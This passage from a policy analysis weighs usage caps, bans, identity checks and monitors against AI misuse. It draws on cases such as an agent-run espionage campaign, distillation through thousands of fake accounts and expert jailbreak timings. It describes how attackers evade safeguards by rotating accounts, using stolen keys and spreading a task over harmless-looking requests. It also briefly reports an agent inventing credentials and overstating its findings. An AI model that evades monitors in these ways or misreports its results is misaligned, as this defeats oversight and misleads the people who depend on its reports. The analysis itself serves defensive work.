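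The purpose was much clearer in a case involving conventional weapons. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The company's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

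This is one of the few records that connect a model's help to a physical test, and it resembles the laboratory trial, where people with a model got further but still often failed. But the group already had relevant expertise and hardware, so the case provides little evidence about novices. Anthropic found the case through internal investigations into suspected weapons development, which suggests that the content of the group's conversations led to its detection. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

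### GTG-1002 and attacks run by agents

The best-known case of an agent doing the work itself is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers disguised their purpose and used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases.

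Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. It doesn't explain how it measured this share. If the remaining work took people as long as before, the same staff could run five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably lower, because Claude sometimes invented login details or claimed to have found secrets that were already public, and someone had to check. The estimate also describes how much labour Claude saved, not whether it made the attacks more likely to succeed. A state-sponsored group might have broken into the same organisations more slowly without a model.

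At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. An agent that makes two requests a second makes 7,200 in an hour. A person sending 23 prompts a day, the average in the Active Site trial, would need more than 300 days to send that many.

Anthropic says only that it detected "suspicious activity" in mid-September 2025, so either the volume or the content of the requests could have exposed the user. Volume is a more likely explanation here than in any of the other cases, because traffic like that would be easy to notice. The company first published the rate as thousands of requests per second and corrected it a day later. During a ten-day investigation, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

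By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals. In one theft, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account. The traffic appeared to belong to the keys' legitimate owners, who also paid for it, so an identity check on the account holder would have found a real customer.

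Heavy use doesn't always look suspicious either. A Chinese company used Claude to run fake personas on more than 20 dating apps. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, far more than the biology researchers sent, but each conversation on its own looked like ordinary role-play. Most of the accounts were connected to known proxy networks, and Anthropic says it often disrupts accounts like these through broader checks for account abuse.

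### Cases that don't appear in the records

Providers can describe only the misuse they detect. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Someone whose questions look harmless and whom nobody reports may not appear in any of them.

This can make the published cases very different from misuse in general. Suppose that, in a hypothetical group of 100 misusers, 20 run agents at high volume and 80 ask a few dozen questions each. If a company detects half of the first group and 5% of the second, it will find ten heavy users and four light ones. Heavy users would then make up 71% of the known cases but only 20% of all misusers. Collecting more detected cases would not fix this. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and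 concluded that the most dangerous attackers stood out for how they coordinated the model's work rather than for their technical skill. This may be true of the attackers it caught, but the sample can't show whether it is also true of those it missed.

The biology cases come from an even narrower source. Most of them involved people getting around regional restrictions, which gave Anthropic a reason to ban them even when the research was ambiguous. The company also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search would not find someone working alone in a country where Claude is freely available. The absence of such people from the five cases is therefore weak evidence that lone novices are rare.

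Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. It uses the biology cases to argue that trusted access is the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities, so it had a reason to pick cases that classifiers handled badly. It also had reasons not to publish, since the report shows its own models helping with work that it considers risky. Gounder reports that Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the company for publishing but noted that both the detection and the disclosure were voluntary. Anthropic believes that no other private company has published evidence of possible biological weapons work on its platform. The others may have had no such cases, not found them or not disclosed them.

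Public records have different gaps, because a case can become public only if someone discovers the AI's role and reveals it. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker lists more than 30 public cases in which terrorists or violent extremists used AI. Expert surveys don't fill these gaps very well. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. Because the question combined the two, the survey doesn't show how many thought the risk had already risen.

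Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself or releasing a pathogen. This is a better reason to think that no attack has succeeded than that none has been attempted, because an attack that made many people ill would be hard to hide, even if investigators never learned that a model had helped. A failed attempt might leave traces only in a provider's logs, or none at all if the person had used an open-weight model at home.

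## When can a cap on volume stop misuse?

A fairly generous volume cap might have slowed the GTG-1002 attackers, whose agents often sent Claude several requests a second. Only an extremely low cap could have affected the one-hour grant application on orthopoxviruses.

### The condition for blocking a task

Suppose that a task takes *R* tokens, the user has to finish it within *D* days, and the provider allows each account *c* tokens a day. Someone with *k* accounts can use at most *k* × *c* × *D* tokens before the deadline, so the cap blocks the task only if

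*k* × *c* × *D* < *R*

Otherwise the user can finish in time, though perhaps more slowly than they would like. The task takes at least *R* ÷ (*k* × *c*) days, and the cap makes no difference to someone who would have taken longer than that anyway. The same formula works for a cap on messages or dollars.

A cap can stop misuse only if the user has a deadline, because otherwise it just delays them. Some attackers do have deadlines. Suppose an attacker has two weeks to exploit a newly announced software flaw before most companies install the fix. A cap of 5 million tokens a day would limit one account to 70 million tokens in that time, which would block an attack that needs 100 million. A second account would raise the total to 140 million, which is enough for the attack.

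*R* also has to include failed attempts. If a 100-million-token run succeeds 3 times in 10, an attacker needs about 333 million tokens per success on average.

### Advice fits under almost any cap

The boiler consultation had 1,000 exchanges, or about 17 a day over 60 days. A cap of 17 messages a day would allow 1,020 in that time and a cap of 16 would allow 960, so the cap would have to be 16 or lower to keep the user from finishing within 60 days. If the user had three accounts, the cap on each would have to be 5 or lower, because 6 messages a day on each would allow 1,080.

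A cap of 5 would still let that user ask 900 of the 1,000 questions. Someone taking advice could drop the least useful tenth of their questions, or put two in one message, and probably lose very little. An agent that runs out of tokens just before the end of a task, however, can fail completely.

Seventeen messages a day is also not unusual. Volunteers in the Active Site laboratory trial averaged 23, and most of the companies' published quotas are higher. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, free users can send unlimited everyday text messages, subject to safeguards against abuse. In April 2026, Google allowed 30, 100 or 500 prompts a day to its Pro model, depending on the paid plan, and customers who ran out could continue with a faster model. The smallest allowance would cover 1,800 prompts in 60 days.

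Other quotas are harder to compare because they don't count messages. Anthropic gives paying Claude users one allowance that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly. How quickly these run out depends on the model, conversation length and effort setting. In late 2025, Anthropic told subscribers to expect at least 225 messages every five hours on its $100-a-month Max plan and 900 on its $200 plan, if they kept conversations short and used a less demanding model. Google has also moved away from daily counts. By June 2026, 9to5Google was listing the limit on one plan as "4x higher than standard limits". These quotas run out faster when the model does more work, so they restrict long agent tasks much more than short written answers.

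The tightest published quota is for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model. *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that a Plus subscriber gets 5 to 45 Astra messages every five hours, subject to a weekly limit. At the low end, using the model in two five-hour periods a day would allow only ten messages. But the low estimate is for demanding tasks, and the limit for a text consultation would probably be closer to 45 messages per period. The same subscriber could instead send an estimated 15 to 150 messages to GPT-6 Sol, or pay to reset the allowance early.

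Usage limits are even looser for customers who pay by the token. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a monthly spending cap of $500 for the lowest standard tier, and the whole consultation costs $120. The lowest standard rate limits for Claude Opus 5.5 are 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. They would allow all 1,000 exchanges in ten minutes, far faster than anyone could read the answers.

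### A daily cap can delay an agent for weeks

An agent is much easier to slow down. In the earlier example of a 100-million-token run, the model wrote only about 500,000 tokens and used the rest for rereading. At 100 tokens a second, the writing would take about an hour and a half, so the whole run might finish in an afternoon. With a cap of 5 million tokens a day, the run would take 20 days.

| Tokens needed | One account | Three accounts | Ten accounts |
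|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20 days | 7 days | 2 days |
| 333 million | 67 days | 22 days | 7 days |
| 2 billion | 400 days | 133 days | 40 days |

The cap of 5 million is hypothetical, and providers' actual limits are far looser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists limits of 1 million tokens a minute for the lowest tier and 40 million for the highest. A customer on the lowest tier could use 5 million tokens in five minutes, 100 million in under two hours and 2 billion in about 33 hours.

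A cap's effect also depends on which tokens it counts. Anthropic's rate limits don't count input that the provider has already stored, which is nearly all of what an agent reads. In the 100-million-token example, only about 1 million tokens are new. A cap of 5 million tokens a day would let an attacker complete one such run every 20 days if it counted all tokens, but five runs a day if it counted only new ones.

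Spending caps are a tighter constraint on agents. Anthropic's three standard tiers have monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000. AISI's runs on its simulated corporate network cost about $85 per 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, the caps would allow 5, 11 and about 2,350 runs of 100 million tokens a month. A 2-billion-token task would cost $1,700, so a customer on the lowest tier would need four monthly allowances. Because the allowance renews on the first of the month, this would take between two and three months. On the highest tier, the cap would cause no delay.

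How a customer reaches a higher tier therefore matters as much as the caps. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Rate limits* listed monthly limits that started at $100 and rose automatically as customers spent more. A customer who had paid $1,000 in total qualified for a limit of $200,000 a month, so money was enough to get a higher cap. Anthropic also assigns tiers automatically, but it bases them on usage history and account standing, and says no deposit or purchase moves a customer up.

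Both companies name misuse as one reason for these limits, but OpenAI's example is someone who floods the service with requests to overload it. The limits apply to whole organisations, which may have thousands of users. OpenAI advises developers to set their own daily, weekly or monthly limits for each user to prevent high-volume misuse.

### The delay shrinks over time

To delay attacks with a cap, a provider would first have to know how many tokens an attack takes. The earlier estimates for a week of skilled work range from about 60 million to billions. With a cap of 5 million tokens a day, that work would take 12 days on the low estimate and more than a year on the high one.

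Better models can reduce these requirements, though not on every task. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. If a 2-billion-token task came to need half as many tokens and the attacker used ten accounts, the 400-day delay would shrink to 20 days.

A fixed spending cap becomes looser over time. If the cost of reaching a given benchmark score keeps falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, then $500 will buy as much work next year as $2,500 to $5,000 buys now. A provider would have to cut its cap every year to keep the same delay.

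Providers have been raising their caps. Anthropic's *Rate limits* listed monthly spending caps of $100 to $5,000 in October 2025 and $500 to $200,000 in December 2026. OpenAI raised GPT-5's lowest paid limit from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute, according to the 2025 forum post *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini API rate limits are now more than doubled*. Higher limits are good for business, and each token costs the provider less as chips and models improve.

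### Thousands of accounts

The formula treats the number of accounts as fixed, but a determined user can open more. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the number of queries an attacker can make as limited by money, by the provider's quotas and monitoring, and by the attacker's ability to get around them.

The best evidence on how far users can evade a cap by spreading their use across many accounts comes from companies copying Claude. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to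 distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

Kundu reports a later, larger case in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. In a June 2026 letter to two US senators, Anthropic alleged that people working for Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, only slightly more than the average volunteer sent in the laboratory trial.

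A cap on each account would have done little to stop copying on this scale. If Anthropic had set the cap at 16 messages a day, just low enough to restrict the boiler consultation, the same accounts could have held 18 million exchanges in those 45 days. A cap of 5 would have allowed 5.6 million.

These campaigns are an extreme case. A company that wants training data needs millions of answers and can pay for thousands of accounts, while a lone novice might manage only a few accounts. But someone who can't run a large network of accounts can still buy access through one, as the reseller's customer did for the orthopoxvirus application.

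Copying on this scale is also easier to notice than most misuse. Anthropic says the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use, and it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic found such patterns by comparing many accounts, since a single prompt could look harmless. A person who divides 1,000 varied questions among three accounts produces much less repetition to detect.

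### Low caps mostly affect legitimate users

An honest customer usually has one account, so a cap low enough to restrain someone with ten restricts the honest customer ten times as much as necessary. To make a 100-million-token run take 20 days for someone with ten accounts, the provider would have to limit each account to 500,000 tokens a day. That is not far above the roughly 370,000 a day that the boiler consultation uses, so a cap meant to slow cyberattacks would begin to interfere with ordinary chat.

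People who misuse the service are also a tiny share of its customers. As a made-up example, suppose a service has 10 million daily users and 2% of them send more than 16 messages a day. A cap of 16 would interrupt 200,000 people every day. If 20 of them were planning something dangerous, the cap would interrupt about 10,000 other people for each one it slowed down.

Even modest restrictions affect many people. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* describes a change that made free and paying users run through their five-hour allowance faster on weekday mornings, California time. Anthropic made the change because of high demand and did not change the weekly limits. An Anthropic engineer estimated that the change affected roughly 7% of users, according to a personal newsletter by swapnoneel123.

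Companies also use generous limits to attract customers. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* raised the weekly allowance for its programming agent by 50%. According to Android Authority, OpenAI temporarily removed the five-hour limit for paying ChatGPT users in July 2026. A company that kept its limits low for safety would risk losing programmers to competitors.

A daily cap would hurt security researchers most, because their work can need as many tokens as an attack. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated network, with 100 million tokens each, could use 1 billion tokens, which would take 200 days under a cap of 5 million a day. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 50 million tokens on each of 71 tasks, so testing one model once on every task could take up to 3.55 billion tokens, or nearly two years under the same cap. The real total would be lower because runs stop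 when they succeed, but several new models would still come out before the test was finished.

If a usage cap led researchers to test agents with smaller token budgets, they would underestimate the danger. AISI estimated how quickly the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete has been growing. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. A cap that applied to testers but not to an attacker with many accounts would hide part of that growth from the testers.

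Providers can avoid this by giving researchers higher limits, but then attackers have a reason to pose as researchers. Anthropic reports that the distillation campaigns often exploited programmes for security researchers, students and start-ups, and it has tightened its checks on all three. Real researchers therefore face extra checks too.

### Fewer attacks at once, and more time to react

The best argument for caps is that they limit how many attacks someone can carry out at once. Anthropic hasn't said how many tokens GTG-1002 used on its roughly thirty targets, but at 100 million each, the total would have been 3 billion. With a cap of 5 million tokens a day, one account would need 600 days to attack all thirty, or 20 days to attack one. Without a cap, an attacker could run all thirty attacks in parallel and finish in about the time one takes.

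A cap on volume is most useful against criminals who will break into any poorly defended company they can find. It can reduce the number of victims each month, though it may not protect the first one.

Caps can also give a provider time to find and stop an attacker. An uncapped agent could finish many 100-million-token runs in the ten days that Anthropic spent investigating GTG-1002. With a cap of 5 million tokens a day, a single account could finish only half of one run in that time.

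Suppose that each account used for an attack has a 10% chance of being caught each day. If a cap stretches a 100-million-token run to 20 days, a single account has a 12% chance of lasting long enough to finish (0.9²⁰), whereas an account that could finish in an afternoon would usually do so before being caught. Ten accounts could complete the capped run in two days, but that is still 20 days of account use in total, so the attacker should expect to lose about two accounts either way. The cap therefore makes success unlikely if the first ban ends the campaign, but the bans barely matter if the attacker can easily replace the lost accounts.

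This calculation assumes that misuse is more likely to be detected the longer it takes. A classifier that checks each request processes the same requests whether they arrive in an afternoon or over 20 days, so slowing the attacker wouldn't make it more likely to detect the misuse. The delay helps when people have to investigate, compare accounts or wait for a victim's report.

Lower limits for new accounts seem a better use of caps than a low limit for everyone. Anthropic may start new organisations in an Evaluation tier, with limits below the standard ones, and raises them automatically as the customer builds a history. The company says this is part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. An attacker who keeps losing accounts would have to start again at the lowest limits each time, while an established customer would rarely notice them.

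Limits on sudden growth in usage could also give an automated alarm time to act before an attack reached full speed. To manage load, OpenAI advises customers already using 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a customer would take a little over two hours to reach 40 million a minute.

None of this does much to prevent the misuse of advice. The provider already has 60 days to notice a novice who spends that long in a laboratory, and a cap that adds another week would help only if something in the novice's questions looked suspicious.

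## Do bans, identity checks and limits on suspicious requests work better?

Someone who asks a model 1,000 questions over two months stays under almost any volume cap. But each question gives the provider a chance to notice what the person is doing, and a single ban can end the attempt if the person can't easily open another account.

### Catching one request in twenty

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, turns this idea into a plan. Redwood wrote it at the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, when a skilled user could get such models to do almost anything. It argues that a company could tolerate this weakness if dangerous help takes many requests, because the company has to catch the user only once.

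If each request has the same independent chance *p* of exposing the user, the chance of catching them within *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In Redwood's example, human reviewers read only the 0.1% of requests that an automated monitor ranks as most suspicious. A skilled attacker's request lands in that group just 5% of the time, but if the attacker needs 100 answers, the company has a 99.4% chance of catching them before they finish.

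Under the plan, the developer removes biology data, especially on viruses and synthetic biology, from its main model's training text. It then offers a second model, with the biology data put back, through a separate service. Customers have to prove who they are, for example with a passport, and pay perhaps five times the normal price. Several monitoring models screen the requests and answers. Some are given only part of the text, so a trick that gets past one may not get past the others. Biologists read the exchanges flagged as most suspicious. If the biologists find evidence of weapons work, the developer bans the customer permanently, reports them to the FBI and may sue.

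The higher price would deter hardly anyone, since it would raise the cost of the $120 consultation only to $600. Redwood wants the higher price to pay for the monitoring and to keep people who don't need biology on the main model. Keeping them there leaves fewer requests to monitor on the biology service, which matters because human review is expensive. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each request, reading 0.1% of requests would take more than 10,000 full-time reviewers on a service with a billion requests a day, but about ten on a biology service with a million.

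The 99.4% figure is far too high if the requests aren't independent. Suppose half of all attackers know how to avoid the monitors completely, and the monitors catch 10% of the requests from the other half. The average is still 5% per request, but the company catches only about half the attackers, however many requests they make. Redwood accepts that the plan fails against someone who can fool the monitors consistently. It hopes that few people could learn to do this, because the company would ban them while they were still practising. To check, it suggests hiring teams of biology and AI experts to attempt 50 varied requests, and launching the service only if the company would very probably catch them.

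A large number of attackers is also a problem. If 200 people each need 100 answers and each has a 0.6% chance of getting them, there is about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. Redwood proposes treating investigations as a warning. If the FBI had more than three open cases involving the service, the company would either shut the service down or spend much more on review.

### How many requests does dangerous help take?

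Redwood assumes that an attacker would need at least hundreds of answers, and possibly thousands. It pictures a small team that has no top experts and needs the equivalent of many hours of advice, but it says it lacks the biosecurity expertise to know whether this is right. The assumption matters a lot because the chance of catching an attacker drops quickly if they need fewer answers.

| Requests that could expose the user | Chance of catching them at 5% each |
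|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

In a footnote, Redwood considers whether 1 to 30 requests could be dangerous, perhaps because the model provides an unusually good idea or points to exactly the right source. It doubts that such help would matter much but says this may be a key point of disagreement.

Some evidence supports the assumption for novices. People in the Active Site laboratory trial sent nearly 900 prompts each on average, and most still failed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes internal studies in which novices who interacted more with a model during a laboratory task were more likely to succeed. The extra advice may have helped, or people who were making progress may have had more to ask about.

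Planning seems to take fewer requests than laboratory work. According to the same report, a model can write a detailed laboratory protocol in seconds, while a human expert needs several hours. The customer who used Claude for a grant application on orthopoxviruses finished in about an hour. A trained team might need help with only one difficult step, a case that Redwood's assumption doesn't cover.

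The *n* in the formula also counts only requests that a monitor could recognise as suspicious. Many of a novice's questions about keeping cells alive would look the same as a biology student's. If only 10 of 900 prompts looked at all unusual, and each had a 5% chance of getting the person caught, the overall chance of catching them would be 40%.

Redwood expects cybercrime to involve far more requests. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so Redwood thinks a model would add to the damage mainly by making their labour cheaper. It suggests that a company could keep the damage below $100 million by keeping criminal requests below 100,000, which implies about $1,000 of damage per request. An agent sending two requests a second would reach 100,000 in 14 hours, so this estimate fits the chatbots of the time better than agents.

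The large number of requests gives the monitor more chances to catch the agent. With a 5% chance of flagging each request, it would flag that agent after 20 requests on average, or ten seconds. No human reviewer can respond that quickly, so the company would have to block the agent automatically, and the monitor's mistakes would then directly affect honest programmers. Redwood also doubts that a company could move hacking skills to a separate service or demand identity documents from everyone who uses its main model.

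### From lost time to risk

Safeguards can also reduce misuse by wasting so much of an attacker's time that they give up. Clymer and colleagues propose an uplift model to estimate how much difference this makes.

They start with the risk if nobody has access to the AI model. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, *a*, and the average damage from a successful one, *D*. They also estimate how long attackers are willing to keep trying, which they write as a probability density *f*(*t*), and the chance *p*_none(*t*) that someone who works for time *t* succeeds without the model. The expected damage per year is then

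*R*_none = *aD* ∫ *p*_none(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the average chance of success across people with different amounts of patience. The published version of this equation uses the success curve for someone using the model without safeguards. This must be a slip, because the uplift could then never be above zero.

The next step is to estimate *p*_pre(*t*), the chance of success with an unprotected model. Someone who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to get *r* answers. With safeguards, they also lose time *E*(*r*) in getting past refusals and replacing banned accounts. Clymer and colleagues assume that the person still makes the same requests in the same order, so they make the same progress but get there later:

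*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

Putting *p*_post into the integral instead of *p*_none gives the risk with the protected model, *R*_post. The uplift is *R*_post − *R*_none.

A made-up example shows how much attackers' success depends on the number of requests they need. In this example, attackers make 10 requests a day, and the safeguards delay them by 0.2 days per request. The time they are willing to keep trying follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so the share still trying after *t* days is *e*^(−*t*/60). Anyone who gets all the answers they need succeeds.

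| Requests needed | Days without safeguards | Days with safeguards | Share who persist without safeguards | Share who persist with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 99% | 97.5% |
| 30 | 3 | 9 | 95% | 86% |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 85% | 61% |
| 600 | 60 | 180 | 37% | 5% |

The safeguards triple the time in every row. This stops about 86% of the people who would otherwise have finished the 600-request task, but fewer than 2% of those who would have finished the 5-request task. Halving the number who finish the 5-request task would require a delay of more than eight days per request.

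The example leaves out the paper's assumption that nobody can succeed in less than two weeks. Under that assumption, the 5-request task wouldn't count as an attempt, so the published model excludes the quick tasks that safeguards do least to prevent. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave open what to do about harms that happen too quickly for the developer to respond.

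When attempts take months, a developer has time to recover from a failure of its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a method that defeated every safeguard at once. In their example, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because attackers still had most of their work to do. The hypothetical developer allowed itself one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. The three-month figure depends on invented inputs, but the reasoning is sound for slow projects.

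The formula's assumption that attackers keep making the same requests fails when safeguards are strong. Suppose the 600-request task takes 120 days without the model, so 13.5% of attackers would persist long enough to finish. With the protected model, the task takes 180 days and only 5% would finish, so the formula gives an uplift of about −8.5 percentage points. In reality, attackers would stop using the model and the uplift would be about zero. Once the safeguards waste more time than the model saves, strengthening them brings no further benefit.

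### How long safeguards hold up against experts

To estimate *E*(*r*), Clymer and colleagues would pay a red team to get harmful requests answered, and record how long each member takes. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as useful as the unprotected model's answer. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty instead of banning them, because they would otherwise spend much of the test replacing accounts. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

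No published test measures the whole curve. The best available figures show how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. The UK AI Security Institute found at least one in every system it tested. Finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

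Protection varies widely between companies and subjects. Davies (2025), whose team at the institute runs these tests, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that getting past one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time a rough measure and attributes the improvement mostly to companies' investment in safeguards. More capable models were only slightly harder to attack.

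Safeguards against cyber misuse may be catching up. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that its researchers had automated the search for universal jailbreaks by February 2026, so hours of expert work may become a less useful measure of how strong safeguards are.

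Seven hours of work is a weak barrier if an attacker has to do it only once. In the earlier example, it would add about a day to the 600-request task, and the share who persist would fall from 37% to 36%. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts, but even if finding a method took ten days, 31% would persist.

A one-off delay of ten days reduces the number of people who finish by about 15%, whether they need 5 answers or 600. The long task becomes much harder only if the attacker is delayed repeatedly, because the company keeps closing the gaps or banning the accounts. Someone who copies another person's method may face almost no delay. The attack that got past a model's safeguards in 10 minutes used a method that was already public.

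A safeguard that took seven hours to defeat before release may take a few minutes once someone has posted how to do it. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper therefore pays people to report jailbreaks, buys them on black markets if a novice could afford them, and updates its models every 24 hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends testing throughout deployment, because new attack methods will appear and more people will try them.

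### Detecting a pattern across requests

Repeated bans depend on recognising the user, which is difficult when no single request looks harmful. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues wrote difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that well-protected models refuse, then measured how well monitors could detect users who had spread a harmful task over many harmless-looking requests.

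AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. An off-the-shelf monitor that judged each request separately had an AUC of 0.60. After training on examples of the same kind of attack, it scored 0.76.

Brown and colleagues then added a memory that stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, which the monitor evaluated together. This raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for the small trained monitor, and from 0.71 to 0.86 for a larger model. A simpler version that kept only the most recent requests was less reliable. Even when the monitor kept the most suspicious requests, false alarms rose sharply if only a small share of a user's requests were harmful.

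With an AUC of 0.86, a company would still make many mistakes. As a rough approximation, suppose that the scores of harmless and harmful users follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless users would then catch about 21% of harmful ones, and a threshold that wrongly flags only 0.1% would catch about 6%.

The same approximation gives a rough check on Redwood's 5%. With an AUC of 0.76 for individual requests, a monitor that flags 0.1% of harmless requests would catch about 1.8% of harmful ones. Over 100 independent requests, it would catch 84% of attackers. With an AUC of 0.60, it would catch only about 27% of attackers over the same number of requests. Redwood's argument therefore works with a monitor less accurate than the one in its example, but only if the monitor is clearly better than the off-the-shelf version.

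These percentages could be too high or too low. The tests used fairly small models that are now old, and a company could run a better monitor. But Brown and colleagues trained their monitor on the kind of attack it would face, which a company can't always do. Real attackers' requests may also be less independent, since a person who finds one subject the monitor overlooks can keep asking about it.

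### What happens after a flag

Redwood would ban a customer as soon as a reviewer found evidence of weapons work in one request. OpenAI usually gives an organisation seven days after a warning before cutting off its access. Someone who sent 23 prompts a day, the average in the laboratory trial, could send 161 in that week, although OpenAI might refuse some of them.

OpenAI can act faster against an individual if the developer attaches a safety identifier to each request. The identifier doesn't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces or between sessions, so the developer has to send the same one for each person every time. Otherwise, one person's requests may look as if they came from several people.

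Anthropic uses account-level summaries to monitor computer use and potentially harmful cyber activity. These resemble the memory that Brown and colleagues tested, but Anthropic hasn't published an accuracy figure for the summaries. Its investigators also watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums, where they may learn about a new method before many people have used it.

A ban delays an attacker only for as long as it takes to get a new account. If each request has a 5% chance of leading to a ban, a 600-request task takes about 30 accounts on average. If strict identity checks mean that each new account takes four days to set up, the bans add 120 days, the same delay as in the earlier example, and only 5% of attackers persist. If a new account takes an hour, the bans add less than four working days and 35% persist.

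### Stolen identities

Identity checks make it harder for banned customers to return, and they let the authorities find them. Redwood would also consider temporarily banning their close associates. The threat of prosecution might stop some people from trying at all. Clymer and colleagues' uplift model leaves out this effect because it counts only lost time, so it may underestimate how well identity checks work against someone with a lot to lose.

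An attacker with a stolen identity can return after a ban, and investigators may start with an innocent person, such as the owner of one of the API keys that the hacktivist used. Resellers cause a similar problem, since the provider sees the reseller's identity instead of the customer's. Someone working for a foreign government may also have little reason to fear the FBI.

A sudden spike in activity may reveal an agent running on a stolen key. Stricter checks would still help against novices, who may not know where to buy a stolen identity and risk exposing themselves when they try.

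### Trusted access

Trusted access can make monitoring more accurate by separating specialists from everyone else. OpenAI's life-science programme separates users this way, as does Anthropic, which offers Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 to vetted users.

Suppose 10,000 biologists cause nearly all the false alarms on a general service. If 9,000 of them move to a vetted service, false alarms on the general one fall by about 90%. The company can then act more quickly on the remaining flags, because fewer come from honest specialists. It can also have people review the vetted service more closely, because that service has fewer users.

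Vetting works best when a person's background is evidence of their intentions. A novice with no laboratory or employer would probably fail the check, but an honest independent researcher might fail it too. The check would be less effective against people like the trained scientists in Anthropic's biology cases, whose credentials might have been genuine. A company that accepts such users still has to monitor what they do.

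### Honest users and their privacy

Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate monitor mostly flags innocent people. If 10,000 honest biologists each send 1,000 requests and one attacker sends 100, a monitor that flags 0.1% of harmless requests and 5% of harmful ones will flag about 10,000 requests from the biologists and 5 from the attacker. Reviewers would have to read about 2,000 harmless requests for each harmful one.

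If the company banned people automatically after one flag, each biologist would have a 63% chance of losing their account. Human review would prevent most of those mistakes, but if the reviewers misjudged 1% of the harmless requests, the company would still ban about 100 biologists. Requiring several flags would protect more of them, but it would also let an attacker ask more questions before being banned.

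Some mistaken blocks would also be hard to reverse. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual safety identifier, and it asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. If a developer complied, a researcher blocked by mistake could lose access permanently. Warnings and delayed answers do much less harm to users flagged by mistake, so they are a better response to weak evidence.

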